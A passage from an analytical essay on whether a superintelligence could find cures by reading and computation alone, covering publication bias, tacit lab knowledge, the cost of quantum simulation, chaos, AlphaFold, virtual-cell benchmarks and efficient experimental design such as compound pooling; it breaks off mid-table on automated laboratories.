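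A superintelligence would presumably know all this and trust each paper accordingly. It might conclude that a certain kind of mouse study is right 30% of the time. That would keep it from being overconfident, but it still wouldn't know which of those studies were right.

### What nobody has written down

The largest measured gap in the literature is in negative results. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the files companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. They never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency's figure was 51%.

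A superintelligence could correct for this bias by reading the agency's reviews, as Turner's team did. Laboratories have no similar duty to report their experiments on cells and mice, so most of biology has no such records to check the published papers against. The missing results would also help a reader avoid repeating failed ideas, as a list of every compound that failed to slow ALS in mice, with the doses, would do.

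Other facts are missing because nobody has looked for them. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, but biologists have concentrated on a small share of them. Aled Edwards and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that about three-quarters of research on proteins still dealt with the 10% that scientists knew about before they sequenced the human genome. If a disease depends on one of the neglected proteins, a reader may find almost nothing to connect the disease to. Searches like Swanson's therefore tend to turn up well-studied genes.

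Some measurements are very hard to make in living people. A doctor can take a patient's blood every day, but not a piece of the brain. Much of what scientists know about the molecules in the brains of people with Alzheimer's comes from tissue taken after death, often after many years of illness. These samples show the result of the disease but not the order in which things went wrong, and because of the identifiability problem, more samples of the same kind would not reveal that order.

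Amodei thinks the quality of biological data is a bigger problem than the quantity. He once worked on methods for measuring large numbers of proteins at once, and says that even those huge datasets were noisy and left out a lot, including the type of cell each protein was in, its location within the cell, and the stage of the cell's life. He quotes a common complaint from biologists that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more or better data, so "Garbage in, garbage out". His answer is that AI could act as a virtual biologist and run experiments to get better data. That is a reasonable defence of the claim about AI that directs experiments, but in making it Amodei accepts that the complaint is right about a system that only reads.

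A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, argues that the success of language models is a poor guide to how well AI will do in medicine. AI companies trained their models on billions of examples of language, music and art, as well as on academic papers about them. A paper about the liver is not an example of a liver in the way that a sentence is an example of English. The post argues that to model human bodies as well as current systems model text, an AI would need detailed measurements from enormous numbers of people, and that these don't exist. In the comments, the post's author guesses that we have 0.01% of the necessary data, but gives no calculation.

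The contrast is a bit too sharp. Biologists do have large collections of examples in this sense, such as DNA sequences and protein shapes, and some of AI's best results in biology have come from learning from them. They mostly lack examples that follow whole bodies over time and record how people's cells and health changed after an intervention. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would learn as today's models do. Medical students learn a lot about livers from textbooks, and a better mind might need far fewer examples than a language model does, although the facts would still have to be in the textbooks.

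One commenter replied that a superintelligence could run trillions of miniature experiments on tissue, or simulate the body starting from its atoms. Both go beyond reading, so even this optimist seems to expect that the existing papers would not be enough. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, finds AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. His opinion is weaker support for the post because he was speaking about the systems of early 2026. Their difficulty may come partly from a lack of examples, but it may also come from poor reasoning, which a superintelligence would not have.

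### Tacit knowledge

Papers also leave out much of what their authors know, including tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people don't write down, such as how hard to shake a tube or what healthy cells look like under a microscope. Authors could easily include some of it if they realised that it mattered.

In the cancer project, Errington and colleagues could not write a complete plan for repeating any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. They had to ask the original researchers for missing details, sometimes only the catalogue number of a chemical or how densely to grow the cells. For 32% of the experiments, those researchers gave no useful help or did not reply. In Brazil, the coordinators deliberately gave laboratories only what was in the published article and let them fill in the gaps themselves. Laboratories that repeated the same experiment often got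 quite different results, even though they had no stake in the outcome.

In a well-known case, two experienced groups, in Berkeley and Boston, kept getting different results from the same kind of human breast tissue. They eventually worked side by side and found that one group stirred the tissue vigorously to break it up while the other rocked it gently. A superintelligence that read both groups' papers might have listed stirring as one of many possible explanations, but it could not have known that stirring was the right one unless somebody had already recorded the effect.

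Language models have read many laboratory manuals and forum posts, so an AI might be able to supply this kind of knowledge itself. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out a set of standard procedures without a teacher. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

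Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. So few people succeeded that the size of any effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the steps.

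Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to show than to describe. But more than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells growing in a dish, a task that experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Some of what people call tacit knowledge is evidently available in online videos.

The trial is only weak evidence about superintelligence. The models it used are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to tell when a model is wrong or what to ask it next. A superintelligence would give better advice, and it could direct technicians who already have the manual skills. If it watched them through a camera, on the first day it might notice the difference between stirring and rocking.

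## Can simulation replace experiments?

A superintelligence might be able to calculate the facts it can't find in the literature. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws behind the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Cells are made of chemicals, so if Dirac was right, a biologist who tests a drug on a cell could in principle have calculated the result instead. Experiments would then only save computation, and a superintelligence with enough computers could skip most of them.

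Dirac's claim has held up well, and hardly anyone expects a cure to depend on undiscovered physics. But replacing experiments with simulation would take an enormous amount of computation, and the equations can't predict anything without initial conditions.

### The cost of calculating everything

Quantum mechanics describes a molecule with a wavefunction, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of the molecule's electrons. Electrons repel each other, so you can't calculate each one separately. Suppose you divide the space around a molecule into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million possible arrangements, and N have 10^(3N). Water has ten electrons, so its wavefunction needs about 10^30 numbers. Aspirin has 94 and needs 10^282, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. All electrons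 are identical, so many of these arrangements are equivalent, but aspirin still has more than 10^130 distinct ones.

Chemists therefore use approximations. For small molecules, they often treat a method called coupled cluster as the standard of accuracy. Density functional theory takes much less computing because it uses only how densely the electrons are packed at each point.

| Method | Growth of cost with size N | Molecule twice as large | Molecule ten times as large |
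|---|---|---|---|
| Full wavefunction on a grid | 10^(3N) | the cost squared | the cost to the tenth power |
| Coupled cluster | N^7 | 128 times the cost | 10 million times |
| Density functional theory | N^3 | 8 times the cost | 1,000 times |

The faster methods are less accurate. A standard test is the band gap of a crystal, the range of energies that its electrons can't have, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED. The simplest form of density functional theory often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested a much slower method, called GW. It did much better, but was still wrong by about 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals. The computing time for GW grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. A computer that could handle 100 electrons in 100 minutes would need about two years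 for 1,000 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000, which is fewer than a typical protein has.

Small errors in calculated binding energy matter in medicine because how strongly a drug binds to a protein depends exponentially on that energy. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes the predicted strength tenfold. That is less than a third of the energy of one hydrogen bond between two water molecules, and a drug may form several hydrogen bonds with a protein.

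Molecules also move, and to simulate this a computer calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. Each step has to be about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) long, or the simulation gets the fastest vibrations wrong, so one second of motion takes about 10^15 steps. Each step depends on the result of the one before, which limits how much extra computers can help. Anton 3, a machine that D. E. Shaw Research built for this purpose, simulates roughly 200 microseconds a day for a small protein in water, a system of some 25,000 atoms. At that speed, one second would take about 14 years. A human cell is far larger, with around 10^14 atoms, and a drug's effects can take much longer than a second. Statins, for example, take weeks to lower a patient's cholesterol.

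When a chemist mixes a drug and a protein in a test tube, the molecules settle into the right arrangement within seconds. Saving computation may be the only advantage of doing the experiment, but simulating the same process with every electron included can take more computation than all the world's computers could do.

These computing times apply to particular methods, though, and someone may find a faster way to the same answer. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, and chemists have used this to reduce the computing time of coupled cluster until, for many molecules, it grows almost in proportion to the molecule's size. In 2013 Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues applied such a method to an entire small protein of 644 atoms. Quantum computers may eventually make other calculations practical, and nobody has shown where improvements like these must end.

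### What the laws leave open

Unlimited computing power would still not be enough for simulation to replace experiments. The laws of physics determine how a system changes, but a simulation also needs the system's starting state. A physicist with a perfect method could calculate the band gap of pure silicon, but would need to know which impurities a particular lump of silicon contained to calculate its band gap.

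A patient is much harder to simulate. The starting data would have to include the mutations in each cell, the number of copies of each protein, the bacteria in the gut and the other drugs the patient takes. Somebody would have to measure most of this, as with the genome sequence.

A tumour of one cubic centimetre contains about a billion cells. Suppose one cell in a million has a mutation that makes it resistant to a certain drug, so 1,000 cells are resistant. If a surgeon removes a sample of 10,000 cells, there is only about a 1% chance that it includes any of them. A perfect simulation based on that sample would almost always predict that the drug eliminates the tumour, but the real tumour would grow back.

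A superintelligence could partly get around missing starting conditions by simulating many possible patients. If a drug worked in nearly all of them, the missing details wouldn't matter. Doctors already do something similar when they give aspirin to people whose cells nobody has examined. But the superintelligence would need data from real patients to know which kinds to simulate and how common each kind is. Some of that data is easy to get. For example, a blood test takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to try a treatment. Missing starting conditions are therefore a bigger problem for an AI that can only read and compute than for one that can also order measurements.

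### Chaos

In a chaotic system, even a very good measurement of the starting state soon stops being useful, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error starts at ε₀ and has grown to ε₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how chaotic the system is. If Δ is the largest error you can tolerate, the forecast is useful for a time of roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast grow at a rate of λ = 0.5 per day, and the initial error is a thousandth of what you can tolerate. The forecast is then useful for 2 × ln(1,000), or about 13.8 days. If you measure the weather ten times more accurately, you get 18.4 days, and if you improve the measurements tenfold again, you get 23. Each tenfold improvement adds the same 4.6 days. (In the real atmosphere it would add less, because the smallest errors grow fastest.)

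Atoms in a liquid are far more chaotic. An error in their positions grows by a factor of about e every picosecond (a trillionth of a second). To predict where each atom in a cell will be one second from now, you would need to know their current positions to about 430 billion decimal places. Quantum mechanics makes that precision impossible, even for a superintelligence.

But doctors rarely need that kind of prediction. We can predict that a kettle will boil without predicting the path of any one water molecule. Whether a drug lowers cholesterol likewise depends on the average behaviour of many molecules. Chaos matters more when the outcome depends on a single rare event, such as which cell first gets a mutation that leads to cancer. Even genetically identical laboratory mice living in the same cage die of different things at different ages. A superintelligence might calculate a person's chance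 of getting cancer very accurately and still be unable to say when it would start. Amodei is right to list chaos among the limits on intelligence, but for most diseases it is probably a smaller obstacle than missing data.

### AlphaFold

The best evidence that computation can replace experiments is AlphaFold. For decades, many researchers tried to predict the shapes of proteins by simulating the forces between atoms. In 2011 scientists at D. E. Shaw Research managed to fold 12 small proteins this way on an earlier Anton machine, but most proteins are larger and fold too slowly. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in the protein-shape contest in 2020, doesn't simulate folding at all. It predicts only the final shape, in roughly these steps:

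1. It searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other.
2. A neural network works with two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one of every pair of positions in the chain. Over many rounds, it uses each table to revise the other.
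3. A second part of the network turns the result into a position in space for each atom. The program feeds this shape back in and repeats the process a few times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the shape is.

DeepMind trained the network by adjusting it until its output matched the roughly 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had already measured.

In the contest, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. The next best entry's typical error was 0.28 nanometres. DeepMind has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The protein-folding step in the FedEx story looks much more reasonable now than it did when Kelly mocked it.

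But AlphaFold needed data from many experiments. Biologists have been collecting protein shapes in a public archive since 1971. Measuring one shape could take months or years, often because the protein had to form a crystal before anyone could examine it with X-rays. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, the 170,000 shapes AlphaFold learned from cost about $17 billion.

All those data were public, so one could argue that AlphaFold's advance required only reading and computing, and that a better reasoner would have made it sooner. Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues later trained a copy of AlphaFold on only 10,000 protein chains, and it came close to the accuracy of the full version. The archive contained about that many structures by 2000, although the databases of related sequences were far smaller then. This is good evidence that scientists sometimes have enough data for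 a major advance years before they make it, but not that a superintelligence could have predicted protein shapes without any measured ones.

AlphaFold also doesn't address most of the steps in developing a medicine. It usually predicts a single static shape for a protein, but many proteins change shape as they work, and some have no fixed shape. A newer version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins and drugs fit together. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs by altering a protein's binding pocket so that the molecule that normally binds there no longer should. The programs mostly still placed the molecule in the pocket. They seem to have learned where such molecules usually bind but not the forces that hold them there.

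Even knowing a protein's exact shape may not lead to a drug that helps patients. Scientists have known the shape of BACE1, an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease, since 2000. Merck's drug verubecestat blocked it very well and greatly reduced levels of the protein fragment that many researchers think causes the disease. In trials that Merck stopped in 2017 and 2018, patients on the drug did no better than those on placebo, and in one trial they did slightly worse.

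### Virtual cells

Predicting that kind of failure would require a model of what happens in whole cells and organs. Several groups are trying to build models, which they call virtual cells, that learn how cells behave from data, as AlphaFold learned protein shapes. The usual test of these models is narrow. Researchers turn one gene in a cell up or down, then measure how active thousands of other genes are by counting their RNA copies. The model has to predict those changes for a gene, or a pair of genes, whose results it hasn't seen.

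Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven large neural networks with deliberately crude rules. In one test, they used results from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had turned up the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The team trained the networks on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half. The crude rule was that two genes act independently, so if turning up one doubles a third gene's activity and turning up the other triples it, turning up both should multiply it by six.

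All seven models made larger errors than this rule, which used no data on pairs. None of them was better at finding the pairs where the rule fails than a baseline that always predicted no change. In a separate test on single genes that were missing from the training data, no model consistently did better than predicting the average of all the training results.

Other groups have found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer beat the leading models with a simple method. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

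An average can do this well because cells react in similar ways to many different disturbances. A model that predicts the shared reaction every time will score highly even if it ignores which gene was disturbed. In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much better their predictions were than the shared reaction. On one dataset, their best method was 2.31 percentage points better at predicting whether the activity of the 100 most affected genes would go up or down. They found no gain on a second dataset and an unclear result on a third.

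The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a public contest in 2025 with new data on 300 genes in embryonic stem cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models had a larger average error than the baseline. However, they had improved at distinguishing the effects of different genes and at identifying which genes would respond. The winners combined neural networks with ordinary statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that the company's entry, a type of model that dates from 1970, led the contest for a while and finished 15th. Turbine is still fairly optimistic, and says that with relevant data, predictions of certain effects can come close to the reproducibility of laboratory results.

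Results from 2026 are more mixed:

- Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. A deep-learning model was the best at identifying which genes respond, but no method worked consistently on types of cell that it had not been trained on.
- Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods. The best was neither deep nor linear. It was a random forest, which averages the answers of many simple decision trees, and it used a catalogue of what biologists already know about each gene.
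- *STRAND* (2026) introduces a model that uses the DNA sequence around each gene. On a measure of how well it told the effects of different genes apart, it scored between 7.11 and 7.23. Chance would give 5.0, and a linear model did no better than chance.
- *The Delta Gap* (2026) again found a trivial linear method ahead of every deep model it tested.

Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Panagopoulos and colleagues noticed that many researchers copy a single prediction many times, as if each copy described a separate cell, before testing whether a change is statistically significant. A hundred copies can make the test statistic more than seven times as large without adding any information. Developers' own results also need independent checks. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reported that its model beat the others in every setting, but that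 model did not come first among the eight that Panagopoulos and colleagues compared. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether the large models are better.

The evidence is clearer on which data help. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave a simple linear model the results of gene experiments on a different type of cell, it consistently beat everything else they tested. Training on measurements of millions of undisturbed cells helped very little, as we would expect from the identifiability problem.

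Researchers can't easily intervene in many of the cells that matter most, such as the neurons of a living patient, so a useful virtual cell would have to apply what it learned from other cells. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that does this better than three deep models. It also reports that several models built to predict the effects of changing a gene were close to chance, in new cell types, at the reverse task of identifying which change had produced a given effect. The reverse task is closer to finding a cure, where researchers know what they want the cell to do and need to find a way to make it do that.

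Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) posed the harder problem of transfer. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell types without any examples of how those cells respond to such changes. Arc planned to announce the winners in the second half of November 2026.

### Could a superintelligence find better approximations?

Today's virtual cells are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. In 2010, programs for predicting protein shapes were often badly wrong about proteins unlike any that biologists had measured, but ten years later AlphaFold showed that the problem was not too hard for a computer.

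*The Delta Gap* gives a rough estimate of how much more a better reasoner could learn from existing data. One way to predict the effects of an untested gene is to copy the results for the most similar genes that someone has tested. When the researchers used an existing model to choose the similar genes, the predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the measured effects. When they chose the genes using the measured effects themselves, which would be unavailable in a real prediction, the correlation rose to 0.592. So a superintelligence that could perfectly recognise which genes act alike could nearly triple the correlation without any new experiments. But a correlation of 0.592 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise, which nobody could predict, and a better method than copying might predict some of the rest.

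Evolution may also partly explain AlphaFold's success. Most random chains of amino acids don't fold into a stable shape, but a living thing whose proteins failed to fold would die, so the proteins that exist are unusually predictable. Cells may be similarly predictable because they have to work reliably in changing conditions, which would give a superintelligence many patterns to find. But evolution didn't select cells to be predictable after a drug or a mutation has disrupted them, and disease involves that kind of disruption.

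In chemistry, a superintelligence could calculate much of its own training data. Accurate calculations are slow but possible for small molecules, and a neural network can learn to approximate them with far less computation. In 2025 Meta released the results of more than 100 million quantum calculations, which had taken about six billion hours of processor time. Microsoft's BioEmu, from the same year, was trained partly on long simulations of moving proteins and can generate thousands of a protein's possible shapes in an hour on one graphics chip. These networks also learn the errors in the calculations they are trained on. Meta's data came from density functional theory, so even a network that learned them perfectly would reproduce that method's mistakes. A superintelligence could probably do far better, and it seems quite possible that computation will replace most of the work that chemists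 now do to find a molecule.

Nobody has a slow but accurate simulation of a whole cell that could produce training data, so the data have to come from real cells. Even some of the strongest supporters of learned models accept this. Markov Bio, for example, argues that biologists should stop insisting on explanations that humans can understand and let machine learning find ways to control living things. But it expects the main limit over the next few decades to be "biocompute", which roughly means the capacity to run experiments on realistic living models of the body. If that is right, better AI would increase the demand for experiments.

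A superintelligence would also need to know when to trust its own approximations. Where good measurements exist, it could make predictions without using some of them, then check its predictions against those, much as the protein contest does. But for a new type of drug acting on a little-studied protein in the human brain, there may be no measurements to check against.

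## How few experiments could a superintelligence need?

When a superintelligence could neither find a fact in the literature nor calculate it, it would have to run an experiment. But it might need far fewer experiments than human scientists do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

They compare waiting for results to the part of a shopping trip that a faster vehicle doesn't shorten. Suppose a trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes. But they argue that a very fast mind could use the wait to find ways to shorten it. It could reread old observations, find faster tests, run many cheap tests side by side, combine tests, build faster equipment, or design things that work whatever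 the answer is.

### Thinking instead of testing

Old observations sometimes contain the answer, as records of Mercury's orbit did for Einstein. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers can sometimes train a robot's controls entirely in simulation. That works because engineers know how solid objects move and collide, but nobody understands a cell that well. In biology, the old data usually have to include a relevant intervention. Inherited gene variants that raise HDL cholesterol acted as one, and they cast doubt on the idea that raising HDL prevents heart attacks.

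Faster tests have been useful in the past. In the early 1970s the biochemist Bruce Ames developed a test that shows within about two days whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Finding out whether a chemical causes cancer in rats takes about two years. Toxicologists still use the Ames test, but they know only from slower studies that it misses some carcinogens, including asbestos. A superintelligence that invented a quick test for a new kind of drug would probably also need some slow results to know how far to trust it.

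Running many unreliable tests can be as good as running one reliable test. If a test is right 70% of the time, the majority of 25 independent repeats is right about 98% of the time. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, relied on this kind of repetition. According to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*, its laboratories read the DNA in the draft about 7.5 times over, so most random mistakes cancelled out. But repetition doesn't remove a mistake that every test shares. *The Big Picture*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, explains that the methods of the time could not read some complex or repetitive stretches, and researchers filled the last gaps only in 2022. Similarly, if the mouse version of a disease differs from the human one, testing a drug on a thousand more mice makes researchers more confident in the same wrong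 answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares use GPS satellites as an example of designs that work either way. They say the satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The real arrangement was slightly different. In 1977 engineers launched a test satellite, NTS-2, with a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. Although this prepared them for both answers, they still ran the test. They left the correction off for about three weeks, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched the correction on.

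Similarly, doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis give antibiotics that kill all the likely bacteria, without waiting for the laboratory to identify the cause. This approach fails when two hypotheses call for opposite treatments. Doctors who were unsure about steroids for COVID-19 could not both give them to a patient and withhold them. Giving ten drugs to cover ten guesses would also expose the patient to the side effects of all ten.

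Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly because they can test a change in minutes, whereas a probe is so expensive that its builders plan very carefully to get it right the first time. Drug companies plan carefully too, since a large trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But probe builders can calculate an orbit, and nobody can calculate what a drug will do in a patient, so most drugs that companies take into trials still fail. A superintelligence would presumably fail less often, but more careful planning would not give it the facts it lacked.

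Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI speeding up its experiments by ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to test, or one that takes instructions by radio. Bacteria already make human insulin, so a drug-making bacterium isn't absurd. But engineering a microbe to make a complicated molecule can be a large research project. Getting yeast to make the raw material for artemisinin, a malaria drug, took roughly 150 person-years. A superintelligence might do it with much less work, but it would probably still have to test some of its designs.

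### The Human Genome Project

Their main example of people removing a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project. They write that planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They add that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with better methods and equipment.

The project did finish early. NHGRI's *The Human Genome Project* gives a target date of 2005 and a completion date of April 2003. Whether it saved money is less clear. NHGRI puts the cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, but the yearly figures in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Budget* add up to about $3.7 billion of US spending from 1990 to 2003, unadjusted for inflation. The National Institutes of Health's share of that is also $2.7 billion, so the apparent saving may depend partly on whose spending is counted. Only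 a small fraction of the money went on sequencing human DNA, and the rest paid for things like new technology and studies of mice, flies and yeast.

The claim about the final two years is wrong, but the true dates are more favourable to Yudkowsky and Soares. Full-scale sequencing began in March 1999, according to NHGRI's *1999*, and the laboratories went from 10% of the genome to 90% in 15 months. They announced the draft in June 2000, nearly three years before the project ended. Only 24% of the sequence was in finished form then, according to NHGRI, so they spent much of the remaining time correcting errors and closing gaps.

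The fast period came after years of preparation. The Human Genome Project Information Archive describes an early phase of building up biological materials, instruments and software, with large-scale pilot studies starting in 1996. Competition also helped. Russo reported in *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* that the project brought its deadline forward with private companies close behind. One of them, Celera Genomics, collected its own data in nine months.

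A superintelligence might have finished the preparation much sooner. But sequencing is unusually easy to speed up, because many machines can read different pieces of DNA at once, and everyone knew from the start what a finished genome would look like. Researchers looking for the cause of Alzheimer's disease don't know in advance which measurements they need, and may have to see one result before choosing the next experiment.

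### Finding one compound in a thousand

A clever choice of experiments can save an enormous amount of work. The usual measure of how much an experiment should teach is its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who suggested in 1956 that scientists who simply want to learn should pick the experiment with the highest expected information. In the notation of *Optimal experimental design* (2024), the gain is

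H(Θ) − H(Θ|Y, ξ),

where Θ is the unknown fact, Y is the result and ξ is the design of the experiment. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. For N equally likely possibilities this is just log₂ N.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works and all are equally likely. The uncertainty at the start is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If you test one compound, it will almost certainly fail and leave 999 candidates, so the expected gain is only about 0.011 bits. If you mix 500 compounds and test them together, 500 candidates remain whether or not the mixture works. The uncertainty falls to 8.97 bits, a gain of one bit, nearly 90 times as much.

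You can do even better by running all the tests at once. Number the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and write each number in binary, with ten digits. Put a compound into the first pool if its first digit is 1, into the second pool if its second digit is 1, and so on. Compound 613 is 1001100101 in binary, so it goes into pools 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10. If those five pools work and the others don't, compound 613 must be the one that works, because no other compound is in exactly those pools.

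| Arrangement | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One compound after another | up to 999 | up to 38 years |
| Half of the remaining candidates each time | 10 | 20 weeks |
| Ten overlapping pools at once | 10 | 2 weeks |
| Every compound separately, all at once | 1,000 | 2 weeks |

*Think Twice* suggested that a superintelligence might do the work of a thousand experiments with ten, and here anyone who knows binary can do that. But the last row of the table shows that a laboratory big enough to run all the tests at once gets the answer just as quickly without pooling. Pooling saves time only when researchers can't run them all at once, as is often the case with animals.

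To be sure of finding the one effective compound among more than 512 candidates, even a superintelligence would need at least ten yes-or-no tests, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. It could use fewer tests if it started with less uncertainty or got more information from each one. If it could rule out all but eight compounds by reading, three tests would be enough. Narrowing the candidates is probably the most realistic way for reading to speed up a cure.

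### Why real pools work less well

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result. All ten pools then give the right result only about 35% of the time, and a single mistake points to the wrong compound or to none. Testing each pool five times and taking the majority result raises the chance that all ten results are right to about 92%. That takes 50 tests, but they can all run in the same two weeks.

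Extra hits cause a different problem. If compounds 1 and 2 both work, pools 9 and 10 come out positive, just as they would if compound 3 were the only hit. A better design can handle this with more tests. For k hits among p compounds, *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) gives a minimum of roughly k log₂(p/k) tests when hits are rare and there is no noise. That is about 66 tests for ten hits among 1,000 compounds. However, the formula is accurate only for very large collections, and the true minimum here is at least 78.

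The same formula holds whether researchers fix all the pools in advance or choose each one after seeing earlier results. Aldridge (2012), in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, likewise found that choosing pools in turn "does not help much". Researchers can therefore plan all the pools at the start and wait for results only once. But *Group Testing* (2019) shows a substantial gap between the two approaches when the tests are noisy and hits make up a fixed share of the collection. Researchers then have to choose between running more tests and waiting for more rounds.

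The main problem with pooling compounds is that they can interfere with each other. If 1% of the compounds poison cells, a pool of 500 has less than a 1% chance of containing none of them, so almost every pool would kill the cells and reveal nothing. The mixture would also be far too strong. At a typical test concentration of 10 micromoles per litre each, 500 compounds add up to 5 millimoles per litre. Two compounds might also do something together that neither does alone. With pools of ten, about nine in ten would contain no poison. Testing 100 such pools, and then the ten compounds from the successful one, would take 110 tests and four weeks. Pooling works much better with things that don't affect each other, such as nasal swabs from different people, which many laboratories combined during the COVID-19 pandemic.

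Better mixing also can't make up for a missing hypothesis. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that to calculate an experiment's expected gain, researchers need a probability for each hypothesis and a model of what they would observe if it were true. If the true cause of a disease isn't among the hypotheses, the experiment with the highest expected gain may teach them very little about it. A superintelligence would surely write a better list of hypotheses than people do, but the less scientists know about a disease, the harder it is to write any list.

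### When one experiment has to wait for another

Researchers can run ten pools together because they can plan all ten in advance. When experiments are serially dependent, researchers can't design one until they have the results of another. Suppose a treatment needs five animal studies, each lasting six months and each depending on the results of the one before. The studies alone take 30 months, however intelligent the planner is. If human scientists would spend a month planning between studies, a superintelligence that planned instantly would finish in 30 months instead of 34.

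A superintelligence could try to save time by starting later studies before earlier ones finish. Suppose it needs a sequence of five six-month studies, each with three possible results, and each result calls for a different next study. Preparing for every possibility would require 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 studies, but they could all run at once and finish in six months. If it could predict each result with 80% accuracy, it could instead start only the five likeliest studies together, and all four predictions they depended on would be right about 41% of the time. When a prediction was wrong, it would have to replace only the studies that came after it in the sequence.

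This uses more animals and money to save time, which could be well worth it for a common fatal disease. But it doesn't work if a later study needs something an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mouse, or if nobody anticipated the result. The discovery of CRISPR's second small RNA in 2011 was arguably such a surprise. A superintelligence could shorten many sequences of experiments by guessing, but it would still have to wait for the surprising results, which are often the most important.

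### Automated laboratories

Researchers have been building machines that choose and run their own experiments for more than twenty years. In an early test, one of these machines had to work out what certain yeast genes do. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that choosing experiments intelligently cost a hundredth as much as choosing them at random, and a third as much as always choosing the cheapest. But the machine was only "competitive with human performance", so people were already making most of that saving. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* makes clear that the machine was also rediscovering known facts.

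Its successors, Adam and Eve, worked on questions with unknown answers. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a laboratory directed by GPT-5. The goal was to find cheaper ways to make a protein in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract, without growing living cells.

| System | Experiments | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
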